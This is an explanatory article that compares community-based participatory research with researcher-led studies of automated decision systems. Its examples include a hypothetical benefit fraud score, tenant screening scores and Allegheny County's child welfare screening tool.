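# Community-based participatory research on automated decision systems, and how it differs from researcher-led studies of AI impacts

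## What is community-based participatory research, and how did it reach computing?

In community-based participatory research, members of an affected community share decisions with trained researchers at every stage, from choosing the question to using the results. Action is one of its aims. It took shape in public health in the 1990s, drawing on older traditions in social psychology and adult education. Computing researchers took it up later, and some now apply it to the software that governments and companies use to make decisions about people.

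Suppose a county gives everyone who applies for housing benefit a fraud-risk score between 0 and 100. A high score sends the file to an investigator, and the county withholds payment until the investigation ends. Some applicants have been investigated three times in two years without anyone finding anything, and they want to know why the software keeps flagging them.

A university team could study the problem on its own by obtaining the county's records, comparing error rates between groups of applicants, interviewing thirty of them and publishing an article. That would be a researcher-led study, even with the interviews, because professional researchers decide its question, method, analysis and publication. In community-based participatory research, the applicants would meet with the team before anyone had settled on a question. They might care less about error rates than about how long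 a flagged family goes without rent money, and the study would then start there. The applicants' group would be a community partner, which takes part as a co-researcher rather than a source of data. In community-led research, the applicants might file records requests and compare their letters from the county themselves, with or without an academic's help. Any of these projects could include an audit, a structured test of what a system does, using its data, code or observed results.

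The county's score is an automated decision system. *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Katell, Dailey and colleagues, 2019) defines the term for community organisers in Seattle as any computer implementation of an algorithm that either helps people make decisions or takes specified actions automatically. The score therefore qualifies even though a human investigator makes the final decision on each file. Katell and colleagues point out that officials could run such a system even in an ordinary spreadsheet program.

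### The principles

Barbara Israel, Amy Schulz, Edith Parker and Adam Becker, of the University of Michigan's school of public health, wrote the classic statement of how such research should work. Their 1998 review of the field lists eight principles and distinguishes research *in* a community, where the neighbourhood is only the place researchers collect data, from research *with* a community, whose members influence every part of the work. *Introduction to Community-Based Research*, from the University of California's agriculture and natural resources division (UC ANR), reprints the review with a summary.

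| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Treat the community as a unit of identity | Work with groups that people feel they belong to. A city may contain several such groups, or none that covers everyone. |
| Build on strengths the community already has | Start from existing skills, networks of trust, and institutions such as churches. |
| Collaborate in all phases | Share control over defining the problem, collecting data, interpreting it and applying the results. |
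| Join knowledge to action, for the benefit of all partners | Tie the results to efforts at change, even where the project itself takes no direct action. |
| Learn from each other and attend to inequality | Researchers learn how residents explain the problem, residents learn research skills, and both share information, money and decisions. |
| Work in cycles | Expect to return to earlier steps, and plan for what happens after the results come out. |
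| Take a broad view of health | Count mental and social well-being, and look for economic and political causes as well as medical ones. |
| Give the findings to all partners | Report in clear and respectful language, consult participants before publishing, and credit or co-author with them. |

Seven of the eight principles apply to automated decision systems with little change. The exception is the seventh, which concerns health. For the county, its nearest equivalent would be to study the benefit rules and the investigators' workload along with the software.

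Israel and colleagues offered the principles as goals that a project can meet to a greater or lesser degree. They had doubts about the most demanding one, and questioned whether it was sensible to train residents in data analysis or better to spend everyone's scarce time interpreting the results together. Two decades later, they described how partnerships in Detroit had handled this in a chapter of the standard handbook, *Community-Based Participatory Research for Health*, edited by Wallerstein, Duran and colleagues (2018). Steering committees there helped to design a survey, interpret its results and plan what to do about them, but chose to leave the data entry and statistics to others. For the board of the Detroit research centre that linked these partnerships to agree on a proposal, every partner had to be at least 70 percent in favour of it.

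Two more principles in the same chapter are a commitment that outlasts any single grant and explicit attention to race, racism and social class. Israel and her co-authors advise other partnerships not to adopt their list unchanged. Negotiating the first version took them nearly two years, and they regard that negotiation as part of how partners come to trust each other.

Nothing in the list requires a particular method. Wallerstein and colleagues call the approach an orientation to research and note that people have combined it with surveys, focus groups, mapping and epidemiology. A statistical audit of the county's score could therefore be community-based participatory research, and long, sympathetic interviews with applicants could be entirely researcher-led.

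### Where the approach came from

The oldest root of community-based participatory research is action research, a term the social psychologist Kurt Lewin coined in the 1940s. Lewin wanted to close the gap between theory and practice by having researchers and practitioners plan a change, carry it out, study the results and plan again. Early studies by his students found that people's productivity rose more when they took part democratically than when they were coerced. This tradition, which Wallerstein and colleagues call Northern, aims at practical improvement and tends to assume that the parties can reach a consensus.

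The Southern tradition began in Asia, Africa and Latin America in the 1970s and was more openly political. Academics left their universities to work with land movements and local organisations, and the Colombian sociologist Orlando Fals Borda became one of their leading figures. He believed that poor and oppressed people could change their conditions through their own action, with research as part of that action. The first international symposium on participatory research met in Cartagena, Colombia, in 1977. When it returned there twenty years later, it drew two thousand delegates from 61 countries.

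Much of the method comes from Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator whose writings the region's dictatorships banned. In his teaching, people identified the problems they shared, discussed the social and political causes, acted, and reflected on the result before starting again. Freire also rejected the idea that a researcher can establish the facts of people's lives separately from how those people perceive them. If he was right, excluding people from interpreting research about their lives makes the findings less reliable, as well as being disrespectful.

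A project in Lewin's tradition would probably bring county officials and applicants together to find a better threshold for the score. A project in the tradition of Freire and Fals Borda would be more likely to begin with the applicants alone, and might well ask whether the county should be scoring people at all.

The two strands came together in United States public health. Many communities distrusted researchers after a long history of research that brought them no benefit and sometimes harmed them. Public health researchers had also begun to doubt that studying individual risk factors could explain the widening gap in health between rich and poor. In 1986 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention launched research centres whose mission included community participation, and in 1995 the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences became the first of the National Institutes of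 Health to fund community-based participatory research. The name combines "community-based", from American public health practice, with "participatory research", from the Southern tradition.

### Participatory design and the road into computing

Computing had its own participatory tradition by then. When employers in Scandinavia introduced computer systems in the 1970s, trade unions feared that the machines would strip skill and value from their members' work. *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research* (Cooper, Horne and colleagues, 2022) traces what followed. Unions and sympathetic designers, drawing on action research, pressed for workers to take a direct part in designing these systems and in decisions about them. Participatory design, which means designing a technology together with its future users or the people it affects,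 grew out of these efforts. By the early 1990s it had reached the main conference on human–computer interaction, the study of how people use technology.

The Scandinavian workers had taken part collectively, through their unions. According to Cooper and colleagues, researchers in human–computer interaction instead tended to choose individuals and invite them to design workshops, often far from where those people lived. The participants' involvement ended once they had given their opinions on a design. For *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design*, Harrington and colleagues (2019) ran two series of such workshops with underserved groups in the United States and came to regard the format as a privileged activity. They describe several problems, including the unintended harm researchers can do by asking people for full accounts of painful personal experiences. From about 2010, a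 small number of computing researchers began to borrow from community-based participatory research instead.

Participatory design and community-based participatory research can look alike. In *Research at the margin*, Racadio, Rose and Kolko distinguish them by comparing two research methods that use photographs. In one of them, photo elicitation, a researcher uses pictures to prompt people to talk, then uses what they say in the researcher's own study. In *Social Photo-elicitation*, Gautam, Shrestha and colleagues used this method with survivors of sex trafficking in Nepal who lived in charity-run accommodation. The women discussed the pictures as a group so that nobody felt pressure to speak up as an individual. This was a thoughtful way to hear people who have reason to stay silent, but the discussions still served the researchers' study.

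In photovoice, participants take photographs and choose the themes, with the aim of influencing decisions, according to Participedia, an online reference work on public participation. *Participatory Noticing through Photovoice* (Lu, Sannon and colleagues, 2023) used the method with Detroit residents to examine safety and surveillance. Three staff members of the Eastside Community Network and one member of The dE'FACTION Project, both local groups, co-authored the paper with University of Michigan researchers.

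The contrast is useful, but using cameras does not by itself make research community-based. A researcher could hand out cameras, set the theme in advance and write up the results alone. Cooper and colleagues accept that the boundary between the approaches is blurred, since some participatory design projects share control over the research. Participatory design does not require this, however. In the county, a design team could invite flagged applicants to rewrite the letter that tells them about an investigation. The applicants might produce a much better letter and still have no say over the score or what the team studied next.

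### Arnstein's ladder

A standard vocabulary for degrees of control comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) drew on experience as chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. Arnstein defined participation as citizen power and ranked eight forms of it, as rungs of a ladder, by how far citizens could determine the outcome.

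The bottom two rungs do not count as participation. Manipulation means seating people on advisory committees so that officials can win their support. Therapy means treating a complaint as a fault in the person who makes it. Arnstein describes a father in Pennsylvania whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent the family home. He complained to the board of the local anti-poverty agency, which invited him to child-care classes instead of investigating the hospital.

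Arnstein calls the next three rungs tokenism. In informing, information flows one way, from officials to citizens. In consultation, officials ask people for their views but still make the decision. Placation puts a few hand-picked citizens on a board where others can outvote them. Citizens hold power only on the top three rungs. In a partnership they can negotiate, under delegated power they have most of the seats, and under citizen control they run the programme.

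Much research stops at consultation. Arnstein describes repeated surveys in which poor mothers said they most wanted a small playground. Most answered without knowing what else was possible, and assumed that a modest request stood a better chance. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked the playground lower if someone had told them that free health insurance was an option. The people who wrote the questions had limited the answers by leaving out such information. Consultation can still do good. Planners in Denver believed that residents needed lessons in how to shop, because local storekeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that those storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques. The planners and residents agreed to set up credit institutions instead, though the residents had no means of insisting on it.

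The newer term "participation-washing" describes projects that organisers present as participatory even though the participants could not change the project's direction. The Tuskegee study is an extreme case of misused participation in public health. The US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in Black men for four decades and withheld penicillin long after it became available. Wallerstein and colleagues recall that the service enlisted Black church leaders and community elders to encourage the men to take part.

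Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought real programmes might need 150 rungs. Hiring local people, for instance, can happen on any rung, whether to sincerely use their skills or to buy their silence. The ladder is also hard to apply to research because a study involves many separate decisions. The county's applicants might write the interview questions but have no say over when the university publishes.

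### Who counts as the community

Placing a project on the ladder requires knowing whose power to measure, but "community" is hard to define. Israel and colleagues use the word for people who identify with one another, share values and interests, and feel some commitment to meeting common needs. These people may live in one neighbourhood or belong to a geographically scattered ethnic group.

Computing researchers have tended to start from the technology. In May 2023 the Computing Community Consortium, a US body that organises workshops on future directions for computing research, held one with 53 participants. About half were computing scholars, and the rest belonged to or advocated for communities that AI systems seriously affect. *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society* (Venkatasubramanian, Gebru and colleagues, 2024), the workshop's report, records participants'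 objection that "community" is ambiguous, since anyone can belong to a community and most people belong to several. They settled on using the word primarily for the people and groups who suffer most from AI's negative effects, as opposed to those who shape how others build and govern it. A computing researcher can fit that definition, but usually has more resources and more influence over what the field studies than others who do.

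The two definitions can pick out different people. Flagged applicants in the county may be strangers with nothing in common except an entry in a database. The workshop's definition would include them all, while Israel and colleagues would probably see them as separate individuals rather than a community. For research on automated decision systems, it makes sense to combine the two and define a community as people who are affected by a system and have ties or a shared interest as a group. Often someone has to build those ties before the research can start.

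Even a well-defined community needs people to represent it. The Detroit partnerships mostly invited representatives of respected local organisations. Israel and her co-authors acknowledge that these people often had more education and income than their neighbours, and that such people are often best placed to take part. They suggest that every partnership ask whether its community members speak as individuals or for a constituency, and to whom they answer. If a tenants' association represented the county's applicants, a flagged applicant who lives in a relative's spare room could fairly ask the same questions.

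## Who decides what in a participatory study and in a researcher-led one?

A tenants' association that represents the county's benefit applicants still has to agree with the university on who decides what. Partners in a research project can share some decisions and leave others to one partner. The table lists nine decisions and who usually makes each one in a researcher-led study and in community-based participatory research that keeps to its principles. Many real projects mix the two.

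| Decision | Researcher-led study | Community-based participatory research |
|---|---|---|
| What is the question? | Researchers choose it, often from gaps in earlier work. | Researchers and community partners choose it together, often from a problem people want solved. |
| Who counts as affected? | Researchers set criteria and draw a sample. | The community helps to say who belongs, and the partners look for people they have missed. |
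| Who consents? | Each participant, one by one. | Each participant, and sometimes a body that speaks for the group. |
| Who gathers the data? | Research staff, or an agency or company that already holds records. | Community members and researchers. |
| Who interprets them? | Researchers, who may check their conclusions with a few participants. | Both partners, before anyone settles the conclusions. |
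| Who is an author? | The researchers, who may thank participants without naming them. | Anyone who did a substantial share of the work, including an organisation. |
| Who sees the results first? | Colleagues, journal reviewers and sometimes the agency that supplied the records. | The people who took part. |
| When does the work end? | When the grant runs out or the article appears. | When the partners agree that it has, often after they have acted on the results. |
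| What counts as success? | A sound finding that holds beyond the case. | A sound finding that also helps the community to get a change it wants. |

### The question and the people it concerns

Whoever chooses a study's question largely determines what it can find. A comparison of error rates might show that the county's score wrongly flags disabled applicants more often than others, but not whether catching a small overpayment justifies leaving someone without rent money for six weeks. According to Cooper and colleagues, practitioners of action research think community involvement matters most in defining the problem and analysing the data. In the computing projects Cooper's team reviewed, researchers usually did both themselves.

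Researchers do not always set the question before consulting a community by choice. A grant application normally has to state the question before there is money to meet people and find out what they would ask. Participants at the workshop Venkatasubramanian and colleagues reported on complained most often about incentives of this kind. Funders favour people with academic credentials, so community members can end up working towards the goals of someone else's proposal. Researchers also need papers and designs to win their next grant, which limits how far they can let a community's experience change the method.

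Researchers have a less visible power when they decide who counts as affected. In *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who bring outsiders into the development of machine-learning systems (software that learns patterns from data). They call these people participation brokers, because the brokers choose who participates and in what. The brokers typically prioritised a system's intended users and reported more difficulty engaging people who are affected by a system but never operate it. They also relied heavily on organisations they already knew.

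The county's investigators are the intended users of its score, so a project that followed the brokers' usual practice could hold lively workshops with no benefit applicants present. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed only brokers and looked for projects with a good reputation for collaboration, so their interviews probably describe more careful practice than is typical.

### Individual consent and group consent

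Before a university team can interview anyone, an ethics committee usually has to approve the plan. In the United States, this committee is called an institutional review board. Its principles of respect, beneficence and justice come from the Belmont Report, a US statement on research with human subjects. According to *We're already doing this work*, a paper on ethical research with community organisations, boards usually take these principles to mean that researchers should obtain informed consent from each participant, try to maximise benefits and minimise harm to participants, and avoid placing the risks on one population while another gets the benefits.

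An information sheet, the right to withdraw and a pseudonym help protect an applicant who agrees to an interview. But suppose the research team also reports that many flagged files come from one apartment block, where families often share an address. The county might respond by investigating everyone in the block. The neighbours never agreed to take part, and changing one applicant's name doesn't protect them. A community may reasonably want a say as a group in whether such a study goes ahead and what the team publishes.

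Ethics boards seldom ask about risks to communities or community consent, even when they review community-based participatory projects. *(Epistemic) Injustice and Resistance in Canadian Research Ethics Governance* cites an assessment of 89 Canadian review forms for such projects. All of the forms covered risks to individuals, but only 20 percent covered risks to communities. All but one covered individual consent, while a quarter covered community consent.

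A form does not show what a board discusses, but the discussions seem to follow a similar pattern. Deeds, Castillo and colleagues (2008), in *An HIV Prevention Protocol Reviewed at 15 National Sites*, counted 82 concerns that ethics committees had raised about a community-level study, and only 17 percent were about the community. Both sets of figures come from health research, where boards have had decades to get used to community partners, longer than they have had in computing.

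Some of the narrowness is deliberate. Under US federal rules, boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, including effects on public policy. This is a sensible limit, because a board that could stop research over how its findings might be used could also stop research that embarrasses the powerful. But in a study of the county's score, the main risk may be how the county reacts to the findings.

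SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, proposes a partial remedy in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*. It recommends that boards identify and try to minimise risks to living people whom the research is likely to expose to harm, even if they are not formally its subjects. The committee accepts that critics have legitimate worries about boards over-reaching, but does not think these justify ignoring people who are not subjects. The recommendation would give the neighbours some protection but no vote.

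Some communities decide for themselves whether to allow research. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research on human exposure* describes several arrangements. The Navajo Nation runs its own review board, which protects its members from studies that bring them no direct benefit. The Indian Health Service, a US federal agency, adds respect for communities to the Belmont principles and expects researchers to show that they understand the community's own research priorities. Near a former nuclear weapons plant in Fernald, Ohio, a citizens' organisation lets researchers use its records only when there is a concrete benefit for the community. According to *Stakeholder-driven, consensus development methods to design an ethical framework and guidelines*, interest in community review boards is growing because academic boards have a limited scope.

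Group consent is difficult when no one can speak for the group. The Navajo Nation has a government that can, but the county's flagged applicants have nothing comparable. A group with the power to refuse could also stop a member from talking about something its leaders want kept quiet. For both reasons, group consent works better alongside individual consent than in place of it. Some studies need neither kind of consent. If the county hands over a file of scores with the names removed, an ethics board may not treat the analysis as research on people, even though it concerns every applicant in the file.

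### Data, interpretation and credit

Whether people answer a survey depends partly on who is asking. HNS, a resident-led research programme in Massachusetts, has trained public housing tenants to survey their own buildings. In *PAR with Tenant Unions* (2026), a summary of the pilot, HNS staff explain that the tenant researchers needed to reflect the languages and cultures of each building, both to write suitable questions and to gain other residents' trust. This is the programme's judgement of its own work, made without a comparison group, but it is plausible. An applicant under investigation for fraud might well tell a neighbour things they would not tell a university researcher they had never met.

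Interpretation is harder to share because it looks like a purely technical task. Cooper and colleagues borrow the term "model monopoly" for the tendency of professional researchers to dominate a discussion once it turns to analysis. Yet even routine steps can involve judgements about people. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) describe a course assignment in which they built insurance risk scores from medical records. The three students had to begin by deleting people whose data lay too far from the statistical norm, and they recognised themselves among the groups they were removing. One discussion question raised the problem, but the exercise continued unchanged. Their paper is a personal account and cannot show how common this is, but it identifies a step where a community analyst would have something to add. For example, an analyst might set aside a household with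 four addresses in a year as an error, and an applicant looking at the county's data might explain that the family was moving between relatives' homes.

Most health journals follow the authorship rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. As Coughlin (2021), in *Coauthorship by patients and other stakeholders with limited knowledge of scientific publishing*, sets them out, an author must meet four conditions:

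1. contribute substantially to the design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. draft the text or revise it critically;
3. approve the final version;
4. agree to be accountable for the work's accuracy and integrity.

An applicant who carried out half the interviews meets the first condition, but can meet the second and third only if someone sends them the draft. Researchers who don't share the draft can therefore exclude a partner from authorship while technically following the rules.

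*Identification and Reporting of Patient and Public Partner Authorship on Knowledge Syntheses* screened nearly 14,000 search results for reviews of medical research and found 37 with patients or members of the public as co-authors. Many more acknowledged significant contributions from such partners but named none of them as an author. Some partners decline authorship, and some want to remain anonymous. One review kept its partners anonymous by listing a network as co-author, which an applicant with an open fraud file might also prefer. Cooper and colleagues warn that requiring a community author on every paper could push people into revealing a stigmatised identity.

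Formal coauthorship policies can help. *Community partner coauthorship for increased implementation science impact* describes one for staff at community health centres and lists recognition, new skills and better chances of promotion among the possible benefits. These are worth more to a salaried health worker than to someone at risk of losing their flat. Researchers interviewed for *The perspectives of people with lived experience, families, and researchers* thought authorship should never be the only reward.

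Researchers learn from a project while it is running, as Cooper and colleagues observe, but any benefit to the community comes much later, if at all. An article that will appear in eighteen months is no use to an applicant with a hearing next month. Few of the projects in their review described how they would measure benefits to the community, or what would happen to the relationship once the researchers had finished. One reason may be that universities count publications, while neighbourhood organisations are more likely to notice whether the researchers still come to meetings.

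### One question in two designs

Many landlords in the United States buy a report on each rental applicant. The report may contain a credit history, eviction cases, criminal records and, increasingly, a score or a recommendation to accept or refuse. The advocacy organisation TechEquity surveyed about 400 California landlords for *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), and almost two-thirds had received reports with some AI-generated score or recommendation. Suppose a research project investigates whether one of these scores treats applicants fairly.

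A researcher-led team would probably begin by turning "fairly" into something it can measure. It would ask the screening company for applicants' past scores, their race, and whether those who got a home then paid their rent. Say the records include 1,000 Black and 1,000 white tenants who always paid on time, and the score had marked 300 of the Black tenants and 150 of the white tenants as high risk. The false positive rate, here the share of reliable payers wrongly marked as high risk, is 30 percent for Black tenants and 15 percent for white tenants. The team would report that the score makes this mistake twice as often with Black tenants.

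The calculation leaves out applicants whom landlords turned away, because they never had the chance to pay rent. If landlords tend to refuse people marked high-risk, the missing applicants include many who were wrongly marked, and the true rates are probably higher for both groups. The team would have to estimate those rates or find landlords who had ignored the score for a while.

It would also have to choose a definition of fairness. If one group has a larger share of people who fall behind on rent, an imperfect score cannot in general meet two reasonable standards at once. One standard is that the score wrongly flags reliable payers at the same rate in each group, and misses unreliable ones at the same rate too. The other is that a high-risk mark is equally likely to be right in each group. Mathematics alone can't settle which standard to use, and renters might have a view on that choice.

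Eviction records cause further problems, both as an input to the score and as a measure of who turned out to be a bad tenant. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Tenant Background Checks Market Report* (2022) cites a study of 3.6 million eviction court records in which 22 percent of state cases were ambiguous or false. The Urban Institute's *Opening the "Black Box" of Tenant Screening* (2025) examined how to match court records to people when the records carry no unique identifier. It found that the overall picture of risk in a screening database depended heavily on subjective decisions about which cases belonged to whom, especially where eviction filings were involved. All this work would lead to an article, probably one recommending better matching, a different threshold or the removal of a variable.

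A participatory project on the same score would start with a meeting of renters, and it might soon turn to a different question. Complaints to the regulator give some idea of what renters would raise. The CFPB's *Consumer Snapshot* (2022) analyses about 26,700 complaints about tenant screening from January 2019 to September 2022, along with interviews and focus groups with 44 renters. More than 17,200 of the complaints were about incorrect information. Renters had the right to dispute it, but the company could take up to 30 days to reply, and by then someone else had the flat. Correcting an error at one company does not correct it at the others, and five landlords around one block might use five different companies. The bureau cautions that people who complain are not a statistical sample of all renters, so the figures cannot show how often errors occur, but that matters less for choosing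 a research question.

The renters might therefore ask why nobody can correct a record in time to get a home. This question needs different evidence, so members could request their own reports, compare them with the court files, and log the dates of the fee, refusal, dispute and reply for each application. They and the researchers would then go through the logs together to find the step where most disputes stall. If the delay usually begins when a landlord fails to send the notice the law requires, the renters would need a campaign about notices, because a more accurate score would make little difference. The group might first produce a sheet telling renters how to get their reports, then a proposal that landlords hold a home while a dispute is open, and possibly an article later.

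Or the renters might ask whether landlords should use the score at all. Screening reports often omit a renter's history of paying rent (Shelterforce, 2025), though that is what a landlord most wants to know. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, a non-profit in Massachusetts, faced this problem while finding homes for low-income families with housing vouchers, which pay part of the rent. The agency's director, David Gibbs, complained in a National Consumer Law Center press release (NCLC, 2022) that the software shut out otherwise qualified families because they had other consumer debt, although they always put rent first. The agency and two renters sued SafeRent, the company behind the score, alleging that it disproportionately harmed Black and Hispanic voucher holders (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*).

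The case ended in a settlement in which SafeRent agreed not to include its score in certain reports, including those on applicants with a voucher, as ABC News reported in *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. The lawsuit was not a study, and the settlement does not prove discrimination. But a team that had asked only how to even out the score's error rates might never have considered withholding the score for some applicants.

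Each design can also miss what the other finds. A researcher-led study could find that a tenant-screening score has the same error rates for every group, but miss that nobody has managed to correct a record. A renters' group made up mostly of people whom landlords had refused could collect logs for years without learning that the score wrongs Black applicants twice as often as others, because it would never see the files of applicants who were accepted.

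### Control and technique

As with the county's score, either kind of study can use any technique. The renters' group, for example, could hire a statistician to compute false positive rates. The two designs differ in who could have changed the question, stopped the work or held back the article.

By that test, much of the sympathetic research on tenant screening is researcher-led. The regulator's staff listened closely to 44 renters and then wrote the report. For *Digital Denials*, NCLC surveyed attorneys, advocates and counsellors, who know renters' problems well but are not the people the score rejects. TechEquity, which campaigns for renters, designed its California surveys with Wonyoung So, a doctoral candidate at MIT, and a market research firm. More than 1,000 renters responded, but as far as the method shows, none of them chose the questions.

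So's projects fall at more than one point on the range. *Which Information Matters* measured how landlords assess screening reports, which required little involvement from renters. Countering Tenant Screening depends on renters' participation. According to the Mozilla Foundation, which helped fund it, tenants contribute their reports and experiences, and So develops tools that let them request information about the algorithms and their decisions. The tenants benefit, but the project is still So's. A co-design workshop in which renters sketch a better dispute form and the organisers decide which sketch to build would fall at about the same point.

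HNS's work with tenant unions is much closer to the participatory end. In Fall River and Brockton, the unions worked with HNS's resident researchers and staff to design, carry out and analyse surveys of their buildings. They took the results to the housing authority and, by HNS's account, got many of the changes they asked for. The surveys covered living conditions, not software.

The pilot went best in buildings that already had strong leaders and residents who trusted one another, and it then spread to other buildings through the Massachusetts Union of Public Housing Tenants. People who apply for private flats are in a much weaker position. They are strangers competing for the same homes, and many do not know that a company has scored them, so they can hardly organise against it. It took a conventional survey by TechEquity to show how few renters knew which company had screened them. When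 asked, 3 percent named a screening company, and 76 percent named their landlord or property manager.

### What researcher-led studies do better

Some patterns in a decision system can be seen only in records covering many people. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied a change in the tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to help decide which clients received housing services. The old tool tended to give white clients higher risk scores than Black clients, and white clients received services at higher rates. The new tool's scores were distributed similarly across racial groups, and staff decisions followed them more closely, but the researchers found no evidence that the gap in service rates had narrowed. Clients, who know at most their own scores and outcomes, could not have found this pattern without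 the county's records from before and after the change. A county is more likely to entrust such records to a university than to a group that criticizes it.

Independence also matters, because a team with no stake in the dispute is harder to dismiss and freer to report a result that the renters would dislike. Even careful advocates are accused of wanting a particular answer. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing*, for example, states that its survey does not establish a causal link between automated screening and racial disparities, and warns that self-reports are never fully reliable. Renters who study their own landlords face the accusation more often. According to *Developing a Participatory Action Research Analytic Network* (Williams, Abreu and colleagues, 2024), which is about housing in greater Boston, residents' expertise is "often dismissed as anecdotal". A team with no stake in the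 dispute is less independent, though, if the company or county that supplies its data can withdraw it.

Researcher-led work can also begin sooner. One project in Cooper and colleagues' review took over 18 months to set up a community advisory board, and the Detroit partners took nearly two years to agree on their principles. A team that already holds a suitable dataset might finish an audit in that time. Speed matters especially with software, because a screening company may replace its score before the renters and researchers agree on what to ask about it.

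## What do different kinds of study find in the same system? Child welfare scoring in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives a risk score to families reported for possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county's human services department introduced it in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports to investigate. Since then, the county's contractors, university researchers and civil liberties lawyers have studied the tool, and other researchers have asked parents and social workers what they think of such scores. Their findings differ partly because they asked different questions. The studies also used different years of data and different versions of the tool, so they can be compared only loosely.

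### From a phone call to a score

When someone reports a concern about a child, state staff first classify the allegation. The county must by law investigate allegations of abuse. It can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly concern neglect, and the score is used only in those decisions. This account comes from the most recent evaluation, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the tool under contract to the county.

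1. A county worker called a screener reads the report. The screener can also look up the family in a database that links child welfare records with records from the courts, the jail and other county systems.
2. The screener runs the tool. For each child in the home, a statistical model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. The model uses records about everyone on the report, including parents, siblings and the person accused. Race is not an input.
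3. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score in the household.
4. If that score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under, the screener sees a "High Risk Protocol" notice instead of a number. The county then investigates unless a supervisor approves an exception. A different notice recommends no investigation for low-scoring families without young children.
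5. An investigator, who does not see the score, visits the home and talks to people such as teachers and relatives. Within 60 days the investigation may end with no further action, with services for the family or, if a court agrees, with the child's removal.

The score therefore predicts a decision by officials and a judge, which is not the same as harm to a child. Some harmed children never come to a court's attention, and a court can remove a child by mistake. The department has described the predicted outcome in different ways. In a review of the evidence on such models, it described the outcome as court-ordered removal (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). On an older version of its web page about the tool, it used "future involvement in child welfare", and on the current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, it uses "a child experiencing harm".

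### Is the score accurate?

The county had good reason to want a tool. Before 2016, screeners could open the same records but had little guidance on how to weigh them, and the county could not check whether anyone had looked. Screeners also seldom learned what happened to a family afterwards, so they had little chance to improve. In 2014 the department asked for proposals, as it recounts in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), and chose a team from Auckland University of Technology led by Vaithianathan.

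The county also obtained an ethical review by Tim Dare of the University of Auckland and Eileen Gambrill of the University of California, Berkeley, who approved the tool largely because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, an analysis of how official documents record participation, Pandey and Saxena (2026) quote the reviewers as finding it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate tool. Their argument depends on the assumption that removal is the right thing to predict. A parent who believes the county removes too many children would see little benefit in a more accurate prediction of which children it will remove.

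The impact evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford University also focused mainly on accuracy. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county then took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. The data covered about 31,000 children before the tool's introduction and 34,000 after, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Rittenhouse and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign that decisions to investigate became more accurate, particularly for white children, though the study had limited power to detect effects.

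Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's second evaluation compared about 31,000 children named in neglect reports before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 named in reports from October 2019 to March 2021. According to the department's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the county became less likely to investigate children with low scores and substantially more likely to investigate those with high scores. The overall investigation rate rose by 2 percentage points. The tool, or the policies that came with it, evidently changed decisions in the intended direction.

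Other effects are harder to attribute to the tool. The chance that an investigation led to an open case fell by 20 percent after the county introduced the tool, but it also fell by 18.4 percent for abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of score. So most of the drop probably came from other policy changes. The pandemic, which began partway through the later period, also complicated the comparison.

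A randomised experiment avoids this problem, but the Allegheny evaluations did not include one. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment elsewhere, covering 4,681 reported families, that randomised whether the team deciding on a family's case could consult a similar score from 1 to 20. Workers consulted it in at least 73 percent of the decisions, and children's wellbeing improved. This is better evidence that a score can help than any before-and-after comparison, but it is weaker evidence about race in Allegheny because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, only 4 percent of children in the experiment's setting were Black, and the score there did not trigger a default investigation.

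### Does it treat Black and white families equally?

Black people make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but more than half of the reports to its child protection system involve a Black child. The scoring tool could reduce or add to the inequality in what happens after a report.

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Minnesota, used four years of screening decisions to examine what would have happened if the score had made the decisions alone. The investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. The gap was 9 points under the actual decisions, made by screeners who had seen the score.

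These figures measure how often the county investigates each group, or would have investigated it. They do not show how many of the investigations were warranted. The 20-point figure also describes an arrangement the county never used, since it designed the tool to work with human supervision.

Cheng and colleagues also interviewed the screeners, who said they looked at a family's whole situation and adjusted for the score's limitations. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from the GroupLens research lab at Minnesota, gives an example. A relative had reported that the parents of a one-year-old were using cocaine and had left the child unsupervised in a filthy house, and records showed past drug problems. A visitor found a clean house, a mother who was a year sober and at home full-time, and a father who had a job but said he was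 using again. A score based on the records would reflect the parents' history but not the state of the house.
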